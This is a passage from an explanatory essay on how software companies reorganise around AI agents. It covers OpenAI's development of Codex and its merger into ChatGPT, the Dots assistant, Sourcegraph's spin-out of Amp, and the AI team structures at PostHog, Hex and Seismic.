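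Sottiaux took over the team that summer and moved Codex back to the user's own computer. Before adding features, he had the agent rewritten so that the part that did the work was independent of the interface. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Codex is built* (2026) describes the working part as a loop that passes messages between the user, the model and the model's tools, such as a program that edits files. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the conversation passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and carries on, which makes long tasks possible.

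None of this depends on the terminal, so the same agent could work inside an editor, a desktop app or ChatGPT itself. Keeping the agent separate from any one interface turned out to be the most important decision in the product's history, although nobody could have been sure of that at the time. It also eased the integration problem that Joshua Gans had warned about, because the agent Sottiaux's team had built could fit into several products.

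The agent still needed a better model. Brockman compared OpenAI's models to students with perfect exam scores who had never had a job. The models did well in programming contests but had no experience with large, messy real-world codebases. A team led by Michelle Pokrass watched programmers at work and turned the model's mistakes into training exercises for GPT-5. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI released Codex as an extension for popular code editors, and by October usage had risen more than tenfold.

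Sottiaux told Shipper that nobody ever decided to give Codex its own line of models. Researchers had begun training coding models to speed up their own work, and the product came from that. People outside OpenAI often assume that its leaders had the foresight to create the separate models, which 一水 lists among the reasons for the team's success.

### An editor that could not edit

The extension was growing quickly, but Sottiaux put the next large investment into a desktop app. He expected people to run five or six agents at once and thought a terminal would be an absurd way to manage them. He gave the project to a core team of four, including Ambrosino.

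They left a code editor out of the app, a decision their own colleagues disliked. A programmer who wanted to change a single word had to ask the agent to do it. Ambrosino reasoned that once people could type in their code, they would expect search, undo, shortcuts and everything else that an editor has. With only four people, the team could not have built a good one.

Every day Embiricos asked everyone on the team whether the app was their main tool. At first they all said no. They were building it in a conventional editor, which the app was supposed to make unnecessary. In November 2025 Google released a coding product with a full editor, and members of the team wondered whether they had made a serious mistake. Ambrosino thought that with the models available that month, the app would not have been good enough to release however well they built it.

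Two better models arrived in November and December. People who had been asking for an editor began leaving comments for the agent and letting it make the changes. By early 2026 the whole team was using the app, and engineers and researchers elsewhere in OpenAI followed. The company released the app on February 2. In *OpenAI launches Codex app to bring its coding models*, Nolan (2026) described the release as an attempt to reach more users.

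Like Claude Code, the app was at first hardly usable even for its makers, and it became useful when the models improved. A manager who judged it by how well it worked in November would have cancelled it. Its success was also partly luck, because if the next two models had been disappointing, the missing editor would now look like an obvious mistake, and the four people might have wasted the winter.

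Codex had 2 million weekly users in March 2026 and more than 5 million by June. About a fifth of them did office work other than programming. WIRED reports that the Codex team had only about 40 people in April.

### From two apps to one

OpenAI had intended from early on to combine its agents. When Codex Cloud came out in May 2025, Every's podcast AI & I described it as part of a "unified super-assistant" that OpenAI eventually wanted to build. In the meantime, though, the company kept its agents' audiences separate. In Every's *Transcript: ‘Why We Switched From Claude Code to Codex’*, Shipper recalls that when GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's theory was that casual users would do their "vibe coding" in ChatGPT, asking for software without reading the code, while senior engineers used Codex.

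That division was still official in February 2026. In Every's *Transcript: ‘How OpenAI’s Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent’*, Shipper asked Sottiaux whether OpenAI was moving vibe coding out of ChatGPT and into the new Codex app, and Sottiaux said he didn't think so. A month later, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would combine ChatGPT, Codex and its browser, Atlas, in one desktop "superapp". Either the plan changed quickly or Sottiaux was not ready to talk about it.

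The merger came on July 9, 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) announced that the Codex app would become the new ChatGPT desktop app and that the company would wind down Atlas. It also introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for tasks such as preparing a budget report or slides. More than 1 million people were already using Codex for things other than software. The new desktop app offered Chat, Work and Codex side by side. On a Mac, its internal identifier still contained "codex".

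Combining the two systems was difficult because ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's computers and Codex on the user's. According to 龙's *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*, Sottiaux said in a podcast interview that OpenAI had to move an agent designed for one person's computer into the cloud and make it cheap enough to include in a $20 subscription for a vast number of people. ChatGPT Work solves this by running all of Codex's working software in the cloud, with a powerful virtual computer for each task. Some users have installed 3D modelling software on these computers, and others have used them to train another AI model.

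The result confused people. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted OpenAI's explanation as a failed attempt to clear things up. Tasks started on the web or a phone ran in the cloud and did not appear in the desktop app, while desktop tasks stayed on that computer. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* also called the merger confusing. Sottiaux later said that the switch between modes was temporary, and that people should eventually be able to do anything in ChatGPT that they could do in Codex, and vice versa.

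So Gans's problem remained. The 2025 rewrite had made it easier to move Codex's agent into ChatGPT, but the conversations, files and menus around the agent still belonged to two different products.

The takeover was also limited to desktop computers. On phones and the web, OpenAI added Work to the existing ChatGPT. The old desktop app remained available as ChatGPT Classic, so anyone who disliked the new one could use that instead.

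By October, Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 40 million weekly users, according to 机器之心. This is eight times the June figure for Codex, but the June figure did not include ChatGPT Work. Much of the increase probably came from ChatGPT users who tried an agent that had appeared in an app they already used. OpenAI said in August that its products reached more than 1 billion people a week, and by the end of September it gave the number as 1.2 billion, so only about one user in 30 was using either agent. These figures suggest that most ChatGPT users were still using it only for chat, although a senior employee had told the Financial Times before the merger that "chat is dead," a remark that The Decoder repeated.

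Like Anthropic when it merged chat and Cowork, OpenAI risked little subscription revenue but took on higher costs. It counts ChatGPT Work against the usage included in each plan, as it already did with Codex.

### The head of Codex gets ChatGPT

Two months before the merger, OpenAI changed who ran its products. Fidji Simo, who oversaw them, had gone on medical leave in April 2026, and Brockman had stood in for her. In May he took over product strategy permanently. The Next Web's *OpenAI merges ChatGPT and Codex under Greg Brockman* describes the new arrangement. Sottiaux became head of core product and platform, responsible for ChatGPT, Codex and the service that sells model access to developers. Nick Turley, who had run ChatGPT while it grew to more than 900 million weekly users, moved to products for businesses and critical industries.

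Unlike Steve Kessel at Amazon, Sottiaux built the new product and then took charge of the old one, much as the executives of Plus Development had taken over Quantum. This arrangement settles which product takes priority, because no senior person is left whose job is to defend the old one.

Turley's new post was not obviously a demotion. The Financial Times reported in June that business customers brought in about 40% of OpenAI's revenue and might bring in half by the end of the year, according to Goria (2026), in *OpenAI readies ‘superapp’ pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports*. But he no longer ran the product that had made the company famous, and his replacement came from a part of the company that had recently been minor.

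The press had reported the plan for a single app in March, while Simo was still in charge, which suggests that the merger did not happen because the Codex side won a power struggle. Simo had her own reasons to want a single app. Her *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026* set out a plan to make ChatGPT a "personal super-assistant" that would help people get their most important work done. Sottiaux's promotion gave control of the merger to the person whose technology it would use. It also suited the company's plan to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's new 'super app' boss hopes to persuade users* that Sottiaux had to convince investors as well as users that OpenAI was about much more than chat.

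Sottiaux's obvious weakness for the job was that he had spent most of his career building tools for researchers, first at Google DeepMind and then at OpenAI. (He moved to California after ChatGPT came out, frustrated that DeepMind had been "sitting on" similar technology for almost two years.) His Codex team had served programmers, and Shipper said that earlier versions of Codex would argue with him and make him feel stupid. Sottiaux now had to redesign a product for nearly a billion people, most of whom had never written code, a job he described to WIRED as "mildly terrifying".

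He planned to begin with small tasks and let people build up confidence. He also preferred a series of small releases to one large one, because AI changes so fast that "you can't really afford to do a big splash and be ...", as he told WIRED. OpenAI still replaced the desktop app in one update, a fairly large release by that standard, though affected users could go back to Classic.

### "Side quests" and a shortage of computing power

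While Codex was growing, OpenAI was closing other projects. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. Google, which had used the same phrase about ChatGPT three years earlier, was catching up. Figures from the research company Similarweb, cited by The Next Web, show Gemini's share of visits to AI websites rising from 5.7% to 21.5% in a year, while ChatGPT's fell from 86.7% to 64.5%.

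Early in 2026 Simo warned employees against being distracted by "side quests", and by May OpenAI had dropped several. It closed Sora, an app for making videos from written descriptions, which used a lot of computing power for the revenue it earned. The closure ended a planned $1 billion investment from Disney. OpenAI also halted OpenAI for Science, which built tools for researchers, and shelved an adult mode for ChatGPT. Bill Peebles, who had led Sora, left the company, as did Kevin Weil, a former chief product officer who had led OpenAI for Science.

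Brockman blamed a shortage of computing power, saying on a podcast that OpenAI did not have enough even for a personal assistant and Codex. Suppose a video app uses $10 million worth of computing a month and brings in $12 million. A company that could buy as many chips as it wanted would keep the app, because it makes a profit. But if the same chips could earn $30 million running a coding agent for customers who are already waiting, keeping the video app costs the company $18 million a month in lost revenue. Because chips were scarce, Sora could be a problem for ChatGPT without taking any of its customers.

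The shortage is a good explanation for closing Sora but a weaker one for merging Codex with ChatGPT, although The Next Web treats both as part of the same effort to economize. One app needs fewer engineers than two, and a single agent can serve both sets of customers. But the merger also gave an agent that may work for hours to people who used to ask short questions, which raises demand for chips. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to save computing power, it would have done better to leave Codex to the programmers. Competition from Anthropic and Google, the share sale, and the million people already using Codex for other work are more convincing reasons for the merger.

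Peebles concluded from the cuts that a research organisation needs some disorder, with room for projects that do not fit the main plan, to do well over the long run. Simo, by contrast, concluded that companies alternate between periods of exploring and periods of focusing, and need both.

Much in OpenAI's own history supports Peebles. ChatGPT was an experiment alongside the main business. Two people built the command-line version of Codex while their colleagues worked on the cloud version. A strict campaign against side quests in the spring of 2025 would probably have ended the command-line version, leaving OpenAI with less to fall back on that summer.

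But the same history also fits Simo's account. Several coding teams explored separately in 2024, and OpenAI combined them in 2025. The desktop app survived the code red, despite the order to concentrate on ChatGPT, because the rest of Codex was already growing fast. People remember the examples that favour Peebles because those projects worked, but Sora was a side quest too.

They may have disagreed less about disorder than about the resources it used. The command-line tool took two people's time, and a company the size of OpenAI could run 50 projects like it with little effect on its other work. A video app with a large audience takes chips away from everyone else every day, and it takes more as it becomes more popular. OpenAI could have stopped experiments like the video app and kept those like the command-line tool, but it is not clear that it did.

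### What became of OAI Labs

OAI Labs, the group at OpenAI that most resembled a product lab, had no visible part in this. In September 2025 OpenAI moved the team that shaped ChatGPT's personality into a larger research group. Joanne Jang, who led the team, left it to start OAI Labs, according to *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. Her new group was to invent and prototype ways for people to work with AI other than typing into a chat window.

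OAI Labs was still hiring five months later. *OpenAI Hires Riley Walz for OAI Labs Team* reports that Walz, an engineer known for websites that attract a lot of public attention, joined Jang's group in February 2026. One of his sites let people browse a collection of publicly released emails as if it were an ordinary inbox, so he was a sensible choice for a team meant to invent unfamiliar interfaces.

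By July, however, Platformer listed Jang among the senior people who had left OpenAI that year. It is not publicly known whether the group continued without her, and no product is known to have come from it. The core of Codex already existed when OAI Labs began, so the lab did not create it.

Ten months is too short to call OAI Labs a failure. Even Claude Code needed about six months to become useful. OAI Labs started just before a code red, which is a bad time to be a small group with no users. Codex had the advantage of solving a problem that OpenAI's own researchers had every day, while a group that looks for new interfaces in general has to find a problem first.

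Simo, who had given the warning about side quests, did not return to her post. She announced in July that she would step down for health reasons and become an adviser. She and the researcher with the most open-ended brief left their roles within a few months of each other.

### Dots

In September 2026 OpenAI released another kind of agent, called Dots. A Dot is a personal assistant with its own computer in the cloud. It can read the calendar, email and work messages that its owner allows it to see, and it acts without waiting for instructions. Brockman said on the podcast No Priors that each morning his Dot lists the messages he hasn't answered and the promises he hasn't kept. It also warns him when he'll have to leave one meeting early to get to the next. He had never asked it to do some of these things.

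MacStories, a website about Apple products, tried a Dot and liked how gradually it asked for more access. Because a Dot runs in the cloud, it looks the same on a phone and a computer. It can see the files on its owner's Mac only if the owner gives permission and the ChatGPT app is open on that Mac.

With Dots, OpenAI has gone back to the idea that failed in May 2025, an agent that keeps working after its owner closes the laptop. Embiricos told Shipper that Codex would also have to return to the cloud. The idea may have a better chance now because the models can work for longer without help, and many more people have had an agent complete a whole task for them. Reading someone's email also requires much less setup than recreating a programmer's computer did.

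Brockman expects the interface to shrink further, and thinks that ideally there would be none. People would reach their agent by voice or text message, and the agent would produce buttons or a chart only when a task needs them. If he is right, the desktop app that replaced ChatGPT Classic will not last long either. OpenAI intends to combine its personal assistant and its work agents, as it did with ChatGPT and Codex.

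It is less clear who built Dots than who built Codex. The most likely candidate is Peter Steinberger, the programmer who created OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that people run themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in February that he was joining OpenAI, where Altman said he would "drive the next generation of personal agents". Dots, which came out seven months later, fits that description. But Altman wrote it before the product existed, and it does not establish that Steinberger led the work or how large his team was. Sottiaux was in charge of the core product by the time Dots came out, so Dots may equally have come from the organisation that had just absorbed ChatGPT.

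Each Dot works all day, so Dots will need a great deal of computing power if many people use them. Brockman had said OpenAI did not have enough computing power for both an assistant and Codex.

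## Sourcegraph and Amp: when the new product leaves the company

OpenAI put the head of its new product in charge of the old one. At Sourcegraph, a much smaller company, the people who built the new product left and took it with them.

Quinn Slack and Beyang Liu founded Sourcegraph in 2013. According to AI Engineer's *Quinn Slack*, they had worked with large banks at the software company Palantir and seen how long the banks' engineers spent reading old code before they could change it. Their main product was code search, which lets programmers search all their company's code at once. They later used the same technology to build Cody, an assistant that answered questions about code, completed lines and wrote tests.

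In January 2025 Slack asked an early agent to change a background colour, and noticed that it ran commands and used the results to check its work. In February Thorsten Ball, an engineer who had left Sourcegraph for another company, returned. He and Slack gave one of Anthropic's Claude models a set of tools and almost no limits on what it could do or spend. They released the result in May as a separate product called Amp.

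### Why Amp was not a new version of Cody

Cody found relevant code, sent it to a model with the user's question and showed the reply. Amp is an agent, so it may call the model dozens of times for a single task. Each call processes the whole conversation so far, so the cost rises quickly.

Suppose a model costs $3 per million tokens (the word fragments that AI developers charge for), and a question to a chat assistant uses 10,000 of them. The question costs 3 cents, so $20 pays for more than 600 such questions. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at each of 30 steps processes almost 1.2 million in total, which costs about $3.50. Discounts for repeated text might bring that down to 60 cents. Even then, a programmer who gave the agent 10 tasks a day would use up $20 in less than four days.

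In Latent Space's *Amp* (2025), a podcast interview with Ball and Slack that September, Ball said one reason for starting a new product was that they realised they "cannot make it work with a $20 subscription", at a time when people found it offensive to ask for more. According to Kukic's *Introducing Sourcegraph Enterprise Starter*, Sourcegraph was charging $19 per user per month for a plan that included Cody, or $684 a year for three people. Slack said some teams of two or three were using Amp at a rate of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

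Amp therefore charged for usage from its first day. In Heavybit's *Ep. #26, The Economics of AI Coding with Quinn Slack*, Slack compared companies that wanted a fixed price per employee to someone asking the power company for unlimited free electricity. He also thought subscriptions, limits and discontinued plans would take up a fifth of his engineers' time.

Slack's claim that fixed pricing is impossible is too strong, because Anthropic and OpenAI include agents in their monthly subscriptions, though they cap each subscriber's usage. Slack acknowledged that they also have an advantage, because they can cheaply offer the use of computers that would otherwise sit idle. Fixed prices have still caused trouble for GitHub, a much larger company than Sourcegraph. In April 2026, it stopped accepting new customers for three of its Copilot plans and tightened usage limits for individuals, saying it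 wanted to keep the service reliable and sustainable (GitHub, 2026).

Sourcegraph could have dealt with the cost by adding an expensive plan to Cody, but its agreements with big customers were harder to change. "These are large contracts, long running contracts," Ball said. The company couldn't tell those customers that Cody now had a mode that cost more and worked completely differently. To avoid being disrupted, he said, "you create a new thing that kinda disrupts the business on its own."

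Christensen focused on what existing customers want, but Sourcegraph's customers had also signed contracts for the old product. A new name freed Slack and Ball from those customers' expectations, and Slack was pleased that some Amp users did not know Sourcegraph had made it.

### Fifteen releases a day

Cody was part of Sourcegraph's platform, so its developers had to follow the platform's release schedule. Some customers also ran the platform on their own servers. Ball said that for Amp the team decided, "Let's build something that allows us to ship 15 times a day."

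Most professional software teams require a second engineer to approve each code change. Slack and Ball skipped this step and put their changes straight into the main version. If somebody broke it, that person or whoever was awake fixed it. By September 2025 the core team had grown to about eight people and still had no formal code review. They used Amp all day to build Amp and relied on this to find faults quickly.

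Ball, whose joking internal title was "dictator of Amp", said the method requires experience because an engineer has to decide many times a day whether a change can be handled as casually as a personal project or needs the care Google would take. Slack found that even very good developers struggled to give up what they had learned about building software. Some of the people who adapted best had only worked at tiny companies.

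The team also dropped features readily. Ball said there was "always a hand hovering over the button" to remove things. About three weeks before the interview, Slack had planned to discontinue the version of Amp that runs inside VS Code, a popular code editor. He changed his mind, partly because agents on the web would need a similar interface.

A large company could hardly have depended on Cody if Sourcegraph had run it this way. Slack said meeting such customers' security, compliance and legal requirements can take nine months. At 15 releases per working day, the product would have changed almost 3,000 times before a customer had finished checking it. Amp's engineers can correct a mistake within minutes, but a bank that runs software on its own servers has to install each correction itself.

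Slack later accepted that the method has limits. In a 2026 interview, he recommended it for fast-moving software where recovering quickly matters more than failing rarely, according to Summify's summary, *Inside the Team That Killed Mandatory Code Review*.

Amp had more help from Sourcegraph than its separate name suggested. Sourcegraph's security team handled Amp's security, and other colleagues ran its servers. Slack said the profit from the existing business "funds a lot of this craziness". Customers' trust in Sourcegraph also let Amp win business without offering consistent pricing or a choice of models.

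This was close to the ambidextrous organisation that O'Reilly and Tushman recommend, with Slack linking the old and new businesses at the top. He favoured the new one, although Jeff Bezos had expected anyone in that position to favour the old one.

Cody's individual users lost their plans as a result of that choice. On June 25, 2025, a month after Amp's release, Yap (2025) announced in *Changes to Cody Free, Pro, and Enterprise Starter plans* that the company would end Cody's free and Pro plans on July 23, giving those users four weeks to find something else. The company would also remove Cody from the $19 plan. Large companies on Cody Enterprise kept it, with a promise of continued support and investment. The enterprise contracts that had made Cody hard to change may also have saved it.

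### The founders leave with Amp

Usage of Amp was growing by more than 50% a month in September 2025. Users complained most about the price, but Quinn Slack did not want to lose money on a cheap subscription. Parag Agrawal, a former chief executive of Twitter, advised him to sell ads. Slack's team first treated the idea as a joke, but that autumn it launched a free version of Amp with ads. By late November the ads covered 80% of model costs, according to TBPN Digest's *Quinn Slack puts ads in a coding agent to make AMP free* (2025). They also made Amp less dependent on the kind of enterprise contract that had constrained Cody.

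Ball wrote that in those months the idea of a separate company went from "a Maybe to an Inevitable". Sourcegraph announced the spin-out on December 2. Slack became chief executive of the new company, and Liu went with him. Twenty people, including Slack and Liu, signed the announcement as co-founders of Amp.

Dan Adler took over Sourcegraph, and Slack stayed on its board. Adler had joined in 2016 and sold most of its first contracts. He had also built up its finance, data and strategy teams, according to LeadDev's *Dan Adler*. The investment firms Craft, Redpoint, Sequoia, Goldcrest and Andreessen Horowitz took seats on both boards. According to HackerNoon's *Sourcegraph spins out Amp to chase the AI coding frontier*, the two businesses had already been operating more independently for 45 days.

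Slack and Adler explained in a joint post that the products had "totally different distribution engines and target audiences". Sourcegraph had to give large companies a consistent product, whether they used it in the cloud or on their own servers. Amp was for developers who wanted to be a year ahead of everyone else, so it had to keep changing.

But those differences had existed since May, and Amp already had its own name, prices and release schedule. The spin-out mainly changed who was in charge. Slack no longer had to divide his time between two businesses, and neither business had to consider the other when choosing customers. He also had a personal reason. According to Summify, he finds a trusted team of 20 more energising than a larger organisation. Mike Krieger felt similarly at Anthropic, which kept him by giving him Labs.

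According to Summify, investors and employees kept stakes in both companies. If a customer leaves Cody for Amp, someone with equal stakes in both may lose little or nothing. Adler loses a customer but has no power to slow Amp down. The arrangement resembles the divided disk drive makers in Igami's simulation, but the simulated companies did not share investors on their boards. If Amp and Sourcegraph ever compete for the same customers, the same five firms will have to advise both.

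Slack compared the spin-out to Yammer's. David Sacks separated Yammer, a social network for workplaces, from the family-history site Geni in 2009, and Microsoft bought it for $1.2 billion in 2012. Sacks later co-founded Craft, one of the firms on the boards of both Sourcegraph and Amp.

### Sourcegraph and Amp in 2026

Without Amp, Sourcegraph has concentrated on helping other companies' agents understand code. In *A note from Dan*, Adler (2025) argued that a big company's code is too large to fit on a laptop, so an agent running on one cannot see most of it. Sourcegraph's Deep Search uses its own agent to answer questions about all of a company's code, and Claude Code, Cursor and Amp can send it questions through MCP.

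Adler also expected agents to take over maintenance. An engineer might ask to remove a faulty component, and Sourcegraph would find every place that used it and send coding agents to make hundreds or thousands of repairs. His team had learned from Amp, he wrote, that not every developer or company was ready to let agents change its code. Deep Search is easier for cautious customers to accept because it only has to find and explain code.

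In February 2026 the company released Sourcegraph 7.0, which Mcbain's *A new era for Sourcegraph* presented as an "intelligence layer" for developers and agents. That month it also began updating its cloud version weekly instead of monthly, according to Lin's *Weekly updates are coming to Sourcegraph Cloud*. Enterprise customers can still use Cody as an assistant in their code editors, but Real Python's *Sourcegraph Cody* notes that Sourcegraph's own pages now give more prominence to Deep Search and the company's other tools.

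Amp has stayed small, at 21 people, partly because hiring was limited during the separation. It has also kept replacing its own product. In a January podcast, Amp's *Episode 9* (2026), Ball said "the assistant is dead, long live the factory". He meant that agents should work by themselves on code prepared for them, instead of one at a time beside a programmer. Amp now runs agents on remote computers that it calls orbs, and by September Slack had stopped developing software on his own computer. In a conference talk, *Think Harder*, Ball (2026) said AI had written 99% of Amp.

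Amp's individual plan now starts at $20 a month, the price Ball had said could not work. But $20 is only the minimum, because Amp passes the cost of the models on to its users, according to Amplifying, a site that tracks AI tools.

Amplifying ranks Amp 19th among coding agents and counts about 56,000 downloads a week from npm, a site that distributes software to programmers. Amp is clearly far smaller than Codex, although its downloads can't be compared directly with Codex's weekly users, because one person can download Amp several times and others use it only on the web. This may not bother Slack, who said in 2025 that he was happy for a customer to give Amp to the 20% of its developers it trusted most and a cheaper tool to the rest.

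Amplifying found no published business figures for Amp, so its finances are hard to judge. *Amp Frontier Corporation*, by Kemper, Liu and colleagues, announced at the spin-out that Amp was profitable. Sourcegraph had helped with security and servers until then, so the claim may have depended on how the two businesses divided those costs.

### What Sourcegraph gained and lost

The spin-out gave Amp lasting freedom over its prices, pace and customers. Had Sourcegraph kept Amp, it could have brought it back under its ordinary controls after a change of chief executive or a bad year in code search, as IBM did with its PC group. The spin-out also spared Sourcegraph the problem that worried Joshua Gans, that of fitting the new unit back into the main business. Customers who want both products can connect them through MCP, but they now have to deal with two companies.

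Sourcegraph also gained from no longer owning Amp, because it can more easily sell its search to Amp's competitors. Cursor, for example, would have had good reason to hesitate before relying on a direct rival for an important part of its product. Anthropic cannot reassure its customers that it isn't their rival while it releases products like Claude Design.

In the spin-out, Sourcegraph lost both founders and the product meant to succeed Cody, whereas Quantum had kept both Plus Development and its managers. Under O'Reilly and Tushman's criteria, Sourcegraph had reason to keep Amp, which was very important to its strategy and had used its money, staff and reputation. By December Amp needed less of that help, so the spin-out made more sense then than it would have in May.

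Whether Sourcegraph can do without Amp depends largely on whether agents will keep needing a separate search product. Adler asked "isn't search dead?" and answered that no improvement in a model will let it guess information it cannot see. If he is right, every new coding agent is a possible customer. But AI developers could build good search for large codebases into their own agents, and Sourcegraph would then have no coding agent to fall back on. Unlike Sourcegraph, investors who own part of Amp have some protection against that.

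## PostHog, Hex and Seismic: separate, merged or linked teams

Sourcegraph's new product ended up in a separate company. Three other software companies kept their AI work in-house but organised it in different ways. PostHog, which sells analytics to software developers, funded a small team to build a rival to its own product. Hex, which makes software for analysing data, broke up its separate AI team. Seismic, whose software helps salespeople prepare and train, has a separate AI team. When other engineers take over one of that team's products, one team member stays with it.

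Almost everything known about these teams comes from the companies themselves. PostHog and Hex described theirs on their own websites, and Fortune's article on Seismic quotes only the executive who set up the team. All three have products to sell and a reason to sound inventive, although PostHog also published some unflattering results.

### PostHog funds its own rival

James Hawkins and Tim Glaser founded PostHog in 2020 and run it as co-chief executives. By August 2026 more than 500,000 teams were using it, 98% of them for free, according to AI Engineer. Customers use PostHog to record how people use their websites and apps, such as which buttons they click, where they give up and what errors they encounter. The established way to study that data is with charts in PostHog's web app.

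Agents have made PostHog's web app less necessary. Hawkins wrote in a PostHog blog post that agents had created most of the previous week's new dashboards, and that use of the company's MCP connection, which lets agents query a customer's data directly, was roughly doubling every month. PostHog's *You need to find product-market fit again (sorry)*, published in August 2026, describes a large customer that connected PostHog to Claude and built its own working prototype of a "PostHog 2.0". Cleo Lant, who wrote the piece and markets the company's new product, thinks founders should treat such a prototype as a warning, because it proves that people want the next version of the product.

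Her article sets out rules for a company that wants to build that version first. The company starts by writing down, in three or four lines, what could make its product unnecessary. It gives the list to a team of three to five people who report to a founder, not to the department they may disrupt. It also decides in advance how it will judge the experiment, what resources the team will get and how long the team can work before anyone considers closing it. These decisions keep the company from dropping a promising product too early or funding a hopeless one indefinitely.

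Lant advises the team to build something before asking existing customers about it. Customers are good at suggesting improvements to a product they like, but they usually ask why the company would risk it for something strange. Christensen saw the same problem. Lant also warns that long-time users compare a new product with the old one and feel every change as a loss, while newcomers show what the new product is good for. She advises against averaging the two groups' feedback.

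PostHog's team shares the company's data but almost none of the web app's interface code. It can therefore change its own screens as often as it likes without disrupting web app users, and it can use years of data that a start-up could not copy.

PostHog followed some of these rules more closely than others. In its goals for April to June 2026, PostHog made Hawkins responsible for launching the new product, while another executive oversaw the analytics teams. The marketing team's goals, also published, defined success as more than 1,000 weekly users and some "online buzz". That target was suitably small, since 1,000 users from 1,000 different teams would represent only about one in 500 of the teams using PostHog.

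But the company's goals also listed launching the product "with pricing" under its revenue target, and the marketing team wrote, "We're betting the farm on it." That is a bigger commitment than an investor makes by putting a little money into a risky start-up. Lant published her rules a few months later, so PostHog may have learned some of them from its own mistakes.

### Three names and a score of 23%

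The product has changed its name twice and its terms of access several times.

| When | Name | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | Twig | Developers willing to try unfinished software |
| May 2026 | PostHog Code | People PostHog let in from a waiting list |
| August 2026 | PostHog Desktop | Anyone |
| By December 2026 | PostHog Desktop | Most existing customers; new ones had to join a waiting list |

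In *PostHog Code and the self-driving product*, Lant (2026) announced the May version, a desktop app for running coding agents. Its main idea was "self-driving", meaning the software finds work for the agents instead of waiting for an engineer to ask.

According to PostHog's launch post, the software collects errors, recordings of people using the product and other signs of trouble, and groups those that seem related. Background agents research the groups and rank them by urgency. An engineer chooses a task, a coding agent writes a fix, and the engineer reviews it. Hours or days later, the software checks whether the figure that revealed the problem, such as the share of people who finish a sign-up form, has improved. If it has not, the agent undoes the change or reopens the task.

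Self-driving turned out to be the most valuable part of PostHog Code, so PostHog moved it into the web app. The remaining desktop app became PostHog Desktop, where several people and their agents share a workspace. The agents build charts or small tools on request. PostHog's *AI platform team structure and collaboration* assigns self-driving to one team and Desktop to another, called Surfaces. In October 2026, PostHog's *Small teams* listed at least nine people on the self-driving team and six on Surfaces. Three of those six, including Lant, also belonged to other teams.

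Lant admits that Desktop did not have product-market fit in August, meaning that it had not yet found enough people who really wanted it. A common test of fit, devised by the marketer Sean Ellis, asks users how they would feel if they could no longer use the product. She also reports that when PostHog asked its own employees before a recent launch, 23% said they would be very disappointed, below the usual benchmark of about 40%.

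She does not say how many people answered or name the product, which was presumably some version of Desktop. The 40% mark is also meant for customers. Employees may be kinder because they know the people who made the product, or harsher because they already have tools they like. Either way, a company that wanted only to advertise its new product would probably not have published the figure.

The pause in sign-ups is harder to interpret because PostHog gives no reason for it. According to PostHog's *The product editor for product builders*, Desktop is unavailable to accounts created since October 1, 2026, and to organisations that have prepaid credits or belong to PostHog's start-up programmes. Cost is a plausible reason, because PostHog charges no markup on the AI models and gives every organisation $20 of free use a month. If 10,000 organisations used the whole allowance, it would cost PostHog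 about $200,000 a month.

### How much of a rival is it?

On its newsletter page, PostHog calls Desktop a "bet against our own flagship product", but its sales advice would lead customers to use both products. PostHog tells its sales staff to start with customers who already use its analytics, let self-driving find problems for those customers in the web app, and suggest Desktop when the customers want an agent to write the fixes.

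PostHog also has little revenue to lose if people switch. It charges for usage, so a customer who stops opening the web app but keeps collecting the same data can still pay the same amount. The replacement effect is therefore weak, as it was for Anthropic's Claude Code.

The MCP connection, which the product organisation built, may be the stronger threat to the web app. It lets customers use PostHog from Claude or a code editor without opening any PostHog app, including Desktop. In its sales advice, PostHog prepares staff for customers who ask why they need a new app when they could have the MCP connection. So PostHog was already replacing part of its main product without a separate team.

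In late 2026 PostHog was still deciding what Desktop should become. One goal in its *Work in progress* is for "Tim and James", evidently the two founders, to determine what the world will look like in a year and work towards it.

### Hex dissolves its AI team

Hex did the opposite in 2025 and got rid of its separate AI product team. About two years earlier, it had launched a set of AI features called Magic and given them their own team of engineers, designers and a product manager. According to Hex's *We got rid of our AI product team*, this worked well at first because a small team could keep up with the technology, make the AI features consistent with one another and learn from its failures.

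The Magic team was adding AI features to a product that other teams were also changing. If another team built a new way to draw charts, the Magic team would then work out how the AI could use it. This often meant redoing part of the work, and Hex missed chances to design the feature around AI from the start. AI features also competed with ordinary ones for resources, and very few of the company's engineers were allowed to work on AI.

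Hex moved the Magic engineers into its existing product teams, which it had organised around technical users, less technical users, and people who manage a company's data. Each team now has a single list of priorities and builds whatever will help its users most, with or without AI.

Hex kept one central group, the AI platform team, for work that all the other teams need. This group trains specialised models, builds tools for testing agents and maintains the software that finds relevant data for them. Its engineers often join a product team temporarily. Two of them worked full-time with the team for technical users on the foundations of an agent for Hex's notebooks, the documents where analysts combine code, charts and text. They then began adapting those foundations for other teams.

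According to Hex, the change multiplied the number of people working on AI features by ten, and engineers who had never worked with AI learned quickly. Using coding agents every day helped by teaching them how such systems work. But the number of people was certain to rise once Hex made AI everyone's job, and it doesn't measure the quality of their work. Hex published no figures for sales, usage or speed before and after the change.

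Hex's experience is a good argument against having a separate team build the AI features of an existing product. It is weaker evidence about self-disruption, because Magic was never meant to replace Hex. PostHog's arrangements suggest that a company can organize AI feature work and self-disruption differently. Its product teams build their own AI features with tools from a central AI group, much as Hex's do, while another team builds Desktop.

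### Seismic leaves someone behind

Seismic had an incubation team before generative AI, but its chief technology and product officer, Krish Mantripragada, rebuilt the team around the new technology. *How Seismic's AI incubation team became its ultimate AI strategy* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes a dedicated group of six engineers. Mantripragada chose people from across the company who could build a whole product themselves and understood what customers needed. He said Seismic "essentially relaxed all rules" for them, including those on which tools they could use and how quickly they could release products.

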